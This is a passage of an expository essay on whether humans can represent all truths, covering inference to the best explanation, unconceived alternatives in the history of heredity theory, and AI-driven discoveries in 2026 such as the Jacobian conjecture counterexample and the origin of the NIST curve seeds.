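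The mathematics enlarged the set of hypotheses that a physicist could reach in a few steps. In four dimensions the Riemann tensor has 256 components, 20 of them independent, but a physicist can write it as one letter with four indices. Rule and Piantadosi describe this kind of chunking, which makes a great difference to a person with limited memory and one lifetime to work in. The representation claim, however, is about truths that people could not reach with any amount of new mathematics, and general relativity was clearly not one of them. Someone interested only in what a person in 1700 could have reached alone might still reasonably say that the space of hypotheses grew.

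### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists can compare only the theories they have thought of, so the theory they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". He argued that believing the chosen theory requires already believing that the truth is probably among the candidates.

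Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* illustrates this with a variation on one of van Fraassen's examples. You hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You think of three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are hallucinating and losing your memory, or the cheese has come to life. You have forgotten about mice, so although the prank is the best of the three, it is still very unlikely to be true.

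The philosopher Peter Lipton replied that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were at least roughly true. Since they got those theories by thinking of candidates and ranking them, he argued, they must also be good at thinking of true ones. The argument has some force, because a chemist explaining a new reaction starts with the periodic table, which rules out many bad ideas.

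But Dellsén points out that "reliably" could mean two things here. If it means that scientists favour the theory their evidence supports, they could do that even if their background theories were false. If it means that they favour the theory closer to the truth, nobody should assume they can, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

Dellsén's example is continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that the continents move, but the evidence at the time arguably favoured the view that they stay put. Among other problems, the continents did not seem able to move as fast as his theory required. The balance of evidence did not change until the 1950s or 1960s, partly because of findings from new oceanographic technology. Geologists had known about the hypothesis for decades, so in this case a lack of data held them back.

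Another defender of inference to the best explanation, Stathis Psillos, also appealed to background knowledge, and challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to be missing from the list than on it. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) answers that van Fraassen doesn't need to show this, because anyone who wants to believe the winning theory needs a reason to think the truth is on the list.

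Davey (2024), in *There are No Bad Lots*, proposes a stricter rule, under which people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Davey argues that this rule prevents bad lots, because people must first know a good deal about the subject. Someone who knew that much about noises in walls would have thought of mice. The rule seems sensible, but scientists who follow it may have to wait a long time before inferring anything if the true explanation depends on ideas that nobody has developed yet.

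### Stanford's argument from heredity

Van Fraassen pointed out that the true theory could be missing from the list of theories scientists consider. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that history gives us reason to expect this. Scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence well, and later scientists have thought of very different theories that the same evidence supported equally well. Stanford concludes that today's best theories probably have such alternatives too. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), he adds that this is a pattern in scientists rather than in theories. Today's theories may be far more successful than the old ones, but it is harder to believe that today's scientists are far more imaginative.

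His main examples are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and produce the same parts in the child. On this theory, a girl has her father's nose because his nose supplied particles for it. Stanford argues in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Darwin missed the possibility of a common cause. The two noses may be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, even if the father's nose played no part in making his daughter's.

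Francis Galton thought that a fertilised egg contains many hereditary elements. A few develop into the cells of the body, and the rest remain dormant and can pass to the next generation. His theory made it hard to explain why children resemble their parents, since the elements that formed the parent's body were mostly not the ones the child received. August Weismann thought that the hereditary material splits up as an embryo grows, until each kind of cell has only the part it needs.

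Galton and Weismann treated hereditary material as something that gets used up, like flour in making bread, but genes are more like the recipe, which the baker can reread. Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, and a skin cell differs from a liver cell mostly because different genes are active in it. This possibility did not occur to Weismann. Galton was certain of the general framework, and wrote in *A Theory of Heredity* that the hypothesis of "organic units" in the body "must lie at the foundation of the science of heredity".

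Schoolchildren now learn the idea that these biologists missed, so human minds can represent it, and the biologists simply failed to propose it. On Stanford's account, the evidence of the time supported the missing alternatives as well as it supported the theories people had, so nobody needed more data to think of them. But biologists needed much more data to find out which theory was right.

Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, ask whether scientists could have conceived of such alternatives at the time, or whether their other beliefs prevented this. They conclude that Stanford's argument is about alternatives that scientists could have conceived. If some were inconceivable at the time, they argue, his scepticism applies only to certain phases of theory change. Even inconceivability in this sense is much weaker than representational closure, because scientists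 can change their beliefs.

Votsis objects that three theories of heredity are too few to support a conclusion about all of science, though he accepts that one book can cover only a limited number of cases. Given three cases out of three, Laplace's rule of succession would put the probability of an unconceived alternative in the next case at 4 in 5. But the three biologists worked on the same question within a few decades and shared many assumptions. If we count them as one case, the probability is 2 in 3. Stanford also did not pick his cases at random.

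Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, reply that biologists have long known the dangers of inference to the best explanation. Darwin called his theory a "provisional hypothesis". This suggests that biologists were less gullible than Stanford's argument implies, but being cautious about known theories does not supply one that nobody has thought of.

### Does modern science explore more alternatives?

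The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber argue that scientific communities may have improved even if individual scientists have not. There are many more scientists now, and they share information much more easily, so somebody is more likely to think of an alternative.

Stanford replies that scientists have also become less free to pursue unusual ideas. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most were amateurs who could study whatever they liked. Professional scientists depend on their colleagues' approval for their jobs and, increasingly since the Second World War, for research money. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved his 72-inch bubble chamber, a device for tracking particles. Stanford also cites a 1977 experiment in which referees rated a paper's methods more highly if its viewpoint matched their own. Better communication can even make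 things worse, since in Kevin Zollman's computer models, communities that share more information agree sooner but are more likely to settle on a mistaken view.

Stanford concludes that modern science is more likely to miss alternatives than earlier science was. He has good evidence that peer review discourages unorthodox ideas, but much less evidence that scientists propose fewer of them than they used to. A much larger scientific community could discourage most unorthodox ideas and still produce more of them than a smaller one did. His own examples weaken his conclusion, because Darwin and Galton had independent means and could pursue any idea they liked, and they still missed the alternatives.

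Stanford is more convincing when he says that improvement isn't enough. To be confident that the true theory is among those scientists have proposed, we would need to know that they have considered nearly all the serious alternatives. Proposing ten times as many theories as the Victorians did would not show this if there are millions of other serious alternatives.

### Survivorship in the historical record

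Historians know that Darwin missed a common-cause theory of heredity because other people later thought of one, and the same is true of every missed hypothesis we know about. If no human mind can represent a truth, historians may be able to describe the question it would answer, but they can't list it among the answers people missed. The list would contain only thinkable hypotheses even if the human latent space left out half of all truths, so it is no evidence against the representation claim.

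The historical record also makes selection look easier than it is. Suppose the available evidence already supports 100 true hypotheses, and people will think of half of them after 10 years and the other half after 1,000. A historian writing a century from now would know of only the first 50 and would calculate an average delay of 10 years, when the true average is 505.

Yudkowsky describes a related bias in *Einstein's Speed*. History books tend to name the scientist who reached a theory first, often someone who needed unusually little evidence. Others might have reached the same theory after a few more experiments if it had not already been found. Famous discoveries may therefore make data seem less important than it usually is.

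Historians could reduce these biases by starting with questions instead of discoveries. They could trace what happened to everything that physicists or doctors listed as unexplained in 1900, including what is still unexplained. This would show more accurately how long selection takes and how often missing data delays it.

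## Discoveries made by AI systems

Mathematicians often pose questions long before anyone can answer them, and in 2026 AI systems began to answer many of these questions. If mathematicians can understand an answer once they see it, they could have represented it all along and had only failed to find it. An answer that nobody could understand, even with patient teaching, would be much better evidence that human minds are limited by the hypotheses they can represent than anything philosophers have offered.

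### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map turns $x$ and $y$ into $x + y^2$ and $y$. It is easy to reverse, because subtracting the square of the second output from the first gives back $x$.

The Jacobian determinant of a map is, roughly, the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For this map, it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant at a point isn't zero, no two points near it go to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture stated that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points anywhere go to the same place, and another polynomial map reverses it.

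A map that keeps neighbouring points apart does not usually have to keep distant points apart. If you wind tape round a pole, for example, neighbouring points on the tape stay apart, but points one full turn apart end up in the same place. According to the conjecture, polynomial maps with a constant determinant could never send two points to the same place. In *One Tiny Map*, Aragon counts 87 years of partial results, failed proofs and famous retractions.

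In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual social media post that the conjecture was false. He had used the company's language model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. If we write $u$ for $1 + xy$, the map turns $x$, $y$ and $z$ into these three numbers:

$$u^3z + y^2u(3u+1)$$

$$y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(3u+1)$$

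$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Anyone who can multiply and add fractions can check that the formulas send two different points to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), $u$ is −1/2. The first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and the other two give 0. The remaining step, showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes a little calculus and some algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

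When Aragon told an AI system about the counterexample, the system at first rejected it because people constantly claim to have settled famous problems. Such claims warrant doubt, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough to confirm this counterexample.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, why brute force was unlikely to find the map. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. About 1,300 coefficients must cancel to zero for the determinant to be constant, but each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Counting symbols, as Ashby might have done, also shows the difficulty. The map takes about 60 symbols to write, and if each could have been any of 50, there are about $10^{100}$ strings of that length. Many other strings would also describe a counterexample,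 but far too few for blind guessing to work.

Mathematicians soon found a more geometric explanation, which begins with multiplying polynomials. The cubic $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, so three different inputs give the same product. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so the linear factor in a given split can still be identified. Multiplication is therefore reversible close to any one split but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

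The hard part is choosing a set of splits equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Still, he rebuilt the example from operations that mathematicians had understood for centuries, so people could already represent this truth but had not found it.

### The seeds of the standard elliptic curves

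Much of the web relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, and in 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for everyone to use. Each came with a "seed", a string of 160 bits. You get one of the numbers that define the curve by putting the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. This was meant to show that nobody had picked the curve by hand.

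The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. It could have tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that this suspicion was reasonable, because the agency did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the best lead, a recollection about Jerry Solinas, the agency employee said to have generated the seeds. Solinas had supposedly hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but the colleague who wrote the code couldn't remember the details. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, repeated the story when he offered a bounty for the answer, and people went looking for the sentence.

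In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude. In under half an hour the model worked out that the programmer had produced the seeds with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, and that there was no joke. This makes a backdoor much less plausible, because a programmer who takes whatever the clock supplies has little freedom to search for a weak curve.

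The two hypotheses lead to searches of different sizes. Five words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can make $10^{20}$ phrases, so finding the right one takes about 66 bits. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so if the clock counted whole seconds and the searchers knew the year, finding the right time would take only 25 bits. They would also have to guess which generator the programmer had used, but few were in common use. A home computer could test all the times for one generator very quickly.

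Any programmer could have represented the right hypothesis, and the seeds had been public for 26 years. But the people hashing sentences could not have found the answer however long they searched, because it was not among the hypotheses they were testing. The learner who considered only two biases for the coin was in the same position.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke to the model. That may have helped, since people tend to stay close to the hypothesis they start from. But the story of the joke had been on the web for years, so the model had probably been trained on it. Someone would have to give the same model the problem with the story included to find out how much the omission mattered.

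### Proofs, counterexamples and the number of tries

Several of the first famous results of 2026 were counterexamples. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two more conjectures announced to be false in late July, one of them 153 years old. This could suggest that machines are good at finding strange objects and much worse at proving that something is always true.

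*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade. According to the same analysis, as quoted in *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026), people working without AI resolved seven of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026, and AI systems, or people working with them, resolved the other 88.

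A separate set of results has nearly the same proportion of counterexamples. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%.

One of the papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Six weeks later Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

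Machines might still only search faster than people, since finding a proof is also a search. If searching faster means trying more candidates, we can roughly estimate how much the extra tries contribute. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model used an average of very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which are words or parts of words, for each result. If each idea took 100 tokens, the model would have tried between 10,000 and 200,000 ideas. Choosing one of 200,000 equally likely ideas takes about 18 bits, which is far too few to pick out a long proof. A mathematician who had one idea a minute would have 120,000 ideas in a 2,000-hour working year.

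The model must therefore have started with very good guesses, ruled out many possibilities at once, or both. Speed helps a laboratory attempt thousands of problems in a few weeks, but on any one problem, the experts had probably already had more ideas between them than the model did. The model's guesses were also far from perfect, since OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and released results on 372.

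Some of the model's advantage seems to come from its knowledge of so many fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a trick, borrowed from the study of dynamical systems, for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that this trick, and two papers that use it, appeared in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease also depended on combining work that specialists had kept separate. Sauer nevertheless calls the solutions "deeply creative", and using a known trick still requires seeing that it applies.

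### Teaching people what a machine has learned

People have quickly used some of these ideas. A week after OpenAI published its result on unit distances, mathematicians adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. But a language model learns from human writing and presents its proofs in human notation, so its ideas come in a form suited to human readers.

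Chess is a harder test. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it stores what it learned as numbers in a neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues extracted some of its concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the moves it chose from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if a second network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games.

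Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time. With so few players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. The researchers had also excluded the concepts that the second network could not learn, which may be the ones people would have found hardest. So the study shows that very good players can learn some machine concepts, but not what proportion.

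People can also do worse after a machine explains something to them. In 2021 Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published trials in which people learned simple two-player games, some with the help of rules a program had worked out. The researchers proposed that such a rule helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is simple enough for a person to learn and takes less mental effort to follow than working out the move without it. Compared with people who learned alone, those given rules inside the window did significantly better, and those given rules outside it did significantly worse.

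People could represent the rules outside the window, which were short computer programs about the kind of game children play. A patient person could have followed them on paper. But they required more than a person can learn and carry out in the time available, which is the limit chunking is supposed to relieve.

### Whether any machine concept is beyond human grasp

An experiment in computer vision provides one of the better arguments that machines use concepts people can't have. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph of, for example, a dog and changed its pixels so slightly that people noticed nothing, but a neural network classified it as a cat. They labelled the picture "cat" and made many more in the same way, with other animals and objects. Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone.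 Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network recognised ordinary photographs of cats far more often than chance.

The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. These patterns help distinguish cats from dogs, but people cannot see them, however long they look.

Ilyas and colleagues discovered patterns in images that image classifiers use but people can't see. This looks like psychological closure, or perhaps only a limit of eyesight. People can't see ultraviolet light either, yet they have a good theory of it, and Ilyas and colleagues were able to describe the patterns mathematically and design an experiment to show they were real. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words for the concepts machines use. If they are right, such a concept may seem alien only because nobody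 has named it yet, as "acceleration" would have seemed to someone with no word for velocity.

A new word helps only if it names something that can be described briefly. A large neural network contains many billions of numbers, and there may be no much shorter description of what it does. Nobody could read all those numbers aloud in a lifetime, let alone understand them. Length is therefore a real limit on what people can represent, but no one has yet produced a machine concept that is short and that people still cannot understand.

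It would be hard to establish that a concept is ungraspable. If grandmasters fail to learn a concept, they may be unable to represent it, or the examples may have been badly chosen. Better examples, a new notation or another year of practice might always help them learn it. People who believe in ungraspable concepts therefore can't prove that they exist with a failed lesson, just as Vlerick argued that they can't rule out every future tool. Their opponents can point to successful lessons, but each shows only that people can grasp the concept it taught.

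In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to be able to use the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers "if and when" they understand them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI models. Many ideas might then remain foreign to people because nobody had taken the time to learn them.

### Where machines run out of ideas

AI systems also have trouble proposing hypotheses. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language models problems with many correct answers and counted how many each model could find. In one task, the model sees a grid from above and must say how blocks might be stacked on it. If four squares are occupied and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, there are $3^4$, or 81, correct answers. In the other tasks, the model must work out what causes what by seeing the effects of disturbing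 one thing at a time, or find logical rules linking the traits of parents and offspring.

The researchers usually asked the models for as many answers as there were correct ones. The models' answers were often mostly correct, but as the number of possibilities grew, the models repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of them. The same happened with real genetic data that more than 100 hypotheses could explain. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than those that don't.

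Chen and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose that a model always gives a correct answer to the block problem, but that five favourites take up 99% of its answers. In $N$ answers, it can be expected to give at most

$$5 + 0.01N$$

different ones. After 81 answers, that is fewer than six of the 81 possibilities. After 810 answers it is still only about 13. A program that chose among the 81 completely at random would be expected to find 51 of them in 81 tries. Simply asking the model for more answers is therefore a poor remedy, although Chen and colleagues found that a more structured way of drawing answers from it helped somewhat.

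The most recent models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025. The systems that solved the problems of 2026 are much stronger and might well score higher. But the calculation applies to any learner, human or machine, that strongly favours some hypotheses over others, and such preferences also make a good guesser fast. A model that nearly always tries the right kind of idea first will solve most problems quickly, but it will do very badly when the answer is of a kind it rarely tries. If it gives some hypotheses zero probability, it will never propose them, even if it can represent them.

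This matters less in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough. In the sciences, several hypotheses often fit the evidence, and a researcher who has thought of only one may not see which experiment to do. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars. They asked everyone to predict which features of an academic paper are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to propose a theory to explain why. They scored the predictions against a separate analysis of a large set of papers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than random guessing.

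| What they had to predict | Average AI | Average person | AIs pooled | People pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, racial inequality | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Single features, gender inequality | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| Pairs of features, racial inequality | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |

The average AI did at least as well as the average person on all three tasks. It did much better on pairs of features for racial inequality, while both did little better than chance on pairs for gender inequality. But pooling each group's predictions about single features for racial inequality raised the human score by 0.17 and the AI score by only 0.06, which put people clearly ahead. People stayed ahead on single features when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. The other differences between the pooled scores could be due to chance.

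Pooling works because different people's mistakes cancel out. The language models' predictions were more alike than people's, so the models tended to make the same mistakes, and adding another model provided little new information. The models' theories were also more elaborate than the human ones, and raters who didn't know who had written them preferred them, but the extra detail did not make the predictions more accurate. The models did revise their theories more readily when the results went against them, which Wason's students found difficult.

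One study of inequality research suggests that 25 models may explore a space of hypotheses much less thoroughly than 25 scientists would, even if each model is as capable as any one of the scientists. Because it covers only inequality research, the study can't settle how people and machines compare in physics or medicine.

### Discoveries that people can check

Nearly all of the most celebrated AI discoveries have come with a way to check them. A few multiplications confirm the collision in Alpöge's map. Anyone can reproduce the NIST seeds by starting the right generator at the right time. A computer can check a formal proof that no human has read, and 42% of the results OpenAI released in October came with a complete formal proof.

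In other fields, such as medicine, checking a hypothesis is slow. Suppose a model has proposed the true cause of a disease, along with fifty false ones that sound equally sensible. Nobody can tell which of the 51 is true until somebody runs the trials, which could take decades. Even the small trial of fish oil for Raynaud's disease ran for 17 weeks, and its result was uncertain. So we can't conclude from the large number of AI discoveries in mathematics that AI systems propose true hypotheses less often in medicine.

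People also chose the questions. OpenAI's model worked on problems that mathematicians had already stated, and djbinder counted problems from mathematicians' papers. An answer to one of these problems confirms or refutes a statement that people could already represent, so we can't learn anything about truths that nobody could put into a question by counting how many of these problems machines resolve.

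If a machine held a truth that no human could represent, people might notice it through the machine's predictions. A program that forecast earthquakes correctly for ten years would convince nearly everyone that it had found something, even if no one could say what. But many true hypotheses would not lead so directly to a prediction people knew how to test. Chen and colleagues could score only answers from a set of hypotheses they had defined in advance, and their program would have marked any other answer as invalid. Developers training a model face the same difficulty, because they can't reward a correct answer they can't recognise.

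## What this implies for the limits of machine intelligence

Three ceilings can limit a mind looking for the truth. The representation ceiling is the range of hypotheses it can represent, the evidence ceiling is how far the available observations favour the true hypothesis over its rivals, and the search ceiling is what it can find in the time it has. Raising one ceiling doesn't help a mind limited by another. For example, a faster computer can't work out the colour of a jellybean that is still in the bag, and more data won't help someone who has enough already but hasn't thought of the answer. How far machines could exceed people therefore depends on which ceilings limit people and whether machines have the same ones.

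### Whether a machine could be a higher kind of mind

If people can explain anything that can be explained, as David Deutsch believes, no machine can have a higher kind of mind than ours. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that a machine could have the same kind. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to emulate any physical object, including a brain, to any level of detail. Deutsch thought that a program with all our cognitive abilities would be a person, and that taking away its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment.

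Wolpert expects our successors, either engineered organisms or AI systems, to arrive within 50 to 100 years and to conceive of things that we can't. Because people will have designed them, they may escape the evolutionary accidents that limit us. He hopes we could then ask them whether any truths are beyond human thought.

A machine without our ancestry would still face the limits of computation. Wolpert describes an endless series of imaginary machines, each more powerful than the one before. An ordinary computer can't always determine whether a program will eventually stop. The next machine has an "oracle" that gives the answer for an ordinary computer's programs, but it can't always determine whether its own programs will stop, so the machine after that needs a stronger oracle. Nobody knows how to build even the weakest of these oracles, and today's AI systems run on ordinary computers.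 If people are Turing-universal, people and machines can represent the same hypotheses, apart from differences in memory.

Wolpert also predicts that networks of AI systems will soon be beyond our understanding, even in theory. They will make agreements with each other in the form of programs, and no general method can predict what every program will do. But this is also true of the programs that people write, and the AI systems would have no general method either.

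Memory does make a difference. The seven billion words a person could read in a lifetime would fit on a cheap memory card. People can also keep track of very little at once. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites evidence that someone imagining how a situation will develop can handle about three causes and six steps. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. A machine could therefore use theories too long for anyone to read, let alone hold in mind.

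Even if Deutsch is right and memory doesn't matter, machines could be far better than people at selection. A beginner at chess can represent every move that the best program can, but will lose every game to it only because the beginner is worse at selecting moves. If a typical position has 35 legal moves and only one is good, finding it takes about five bits of information, and finding 40 good moves in a row takes about 200. Deutsch thinks that all people are universal explainers, but he also says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most. His argument doesn't rule out a machine that is thousands of times as productive as that person.

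Deutsch was much less successful at predicting how people would build such machines. He wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress in six decades and needed better philosophy first. He compared treating a mind as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. Yet developers used much the same approach to build the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, training them on text and rewarding them for good answers. Deutsch could reply that these systems aren't people, since humans still chose the problems, but it is hard to deny that the systems produce new ideas.

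### Three frames of a falling apple

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern only observers on Earth can see. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. After seven weeks they have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid. After ten years of work, they have two main theories. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a kind of computer program. A second grid then arrives, which fits only the first theory and shows that some of the objects are moving. The third shows how their motion is changing. By the fifth grid, people know almost exactly what they will see before it arrives.

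Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. Two frames show how fast the apple is moving, and a third shows that it is speeding up. In theory, the only limit on such inference is that a bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and three frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits.

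The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that counting bits is misleading because most of them are redundant or have nothing to do with gravity. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but a webcam video of two falling apples wouldn't show their attraction. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, this attraction would move each of them by about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times too small.) If a pixel covers a millimetre, that is less than a 700,000th of a pixel, and a slight breeze would move the apples much further.

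The video wouldn't show how gravity depends on distance either. By Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the centre of the Earth, so an apple's acceleration increases by about 6 parts in ten million as it falls two metres. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, the increase would be about 9 parts in ten million, and no webcam could detect the difference.

Simpler hypotheses also fit the frames. Everything might accelerate downwards at a fixed rate, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to assume an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times as massive as the apple. titotal illustrates the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains no law of gravity, so no mind could have worked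 out general relativity from the pictures.

In Yudkowsky's defence, he says only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not that it would believe it. But he takes Solomonoff's ideal learner as the standard for making full use of data, and that learner considers every computable hypothesis before it sees anything, so the claim is true of it whether or not it sees an apple. The more important question is how much the frames would raise the theory's probability. Suppose a program based on general relativity is 100 bits longer than one in which everything accelerates downwards. It starts out $2^{100}$ times less likely, and if the two programs predict the same pixels, the frames don't change the odds. Yudkowsky could answer that apples and grass contain subtler clues, because the true physics has to explain how such things can exist, but titotal's pictures show apples and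 grass too.

Yudkowsky's broader point holds despite these objections. Einstein had nearly all the observations he needed for years before he settled on the right equations, so a better reasoner could have found them much sooner. On many questions, people probably learn far less from their evidence than they could. We can't infer from this how much the evidence allows anyone to learn on a particular question, but that limit is the same for a machine with the same data and background knowledge.

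### Experiments and waiting

A machine limited by its evidence could gather more by doing experiments, as people do. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects using a 160-kilogram ball, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. As titotal points out, nobody could do this kind of experiment by accident.

Experiments limit how much fast thinking can help. Suppose a project takes people ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for results. A machine that thinks a million times faster but does the same experiments would still take six years.

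The machine could save more time by choosing better experiments. If a disease has 4,096 possible causes and each experiment takes six months and gives a yes or a no, testing the causes one at a time could take about 2,000 years. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining causes, 12 experiments are enough, which takes six years. The machine might even finish in six months by giving each cause a 12-digit binary number and running 12 experiments at once, each designed to test one digit. Real diseases rarely allow such neat experiments, and if the body takes six months to respond, even a more intelligent machine would have to wait that long for the results.

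In mathematics and games, a computer can produce its own evidence. AlphaZero could play millions of games of chess against itself because the rules let it simulate the game perfectly. In 2016 Sotala predicted that AI systems could master mathematics and software security largely without interacting with the outside world, while physics would probably require new experiments. He also suggested combining programs that identify valid steps in a proof with a learned intuition for which steps are worth taking. This was a good forecast, since the systems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026 had that kind of intuition, and proof-checking programs confirmed many of their results.

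### How much better than people anyone could be

The available evidence limits how well some questions can be answered, whatever experiments people do. Small errors in a weather forecast grow with time. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise by 40. History may be even less predictable. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

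Sotala still expects machines to predict events much better than most people, because some people already do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting tournament that measured error on a scale where a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who always guessed would score 0.5. After one year, the best forecasters averaged 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. They were more accurate partly because they considered more ways an event might happen, and a machine with a larger working memory could consider many more.

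In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are few real tasks in which human limits matter as much as they do in chess. They thought trained people were already close to the best anyone could do at persuading others to act against their own interests, and at forecasting elections, where the remaining errors come from chance. They therefore predicted that AI systems would not do much better at these tasks than good teams of people with simple tools.

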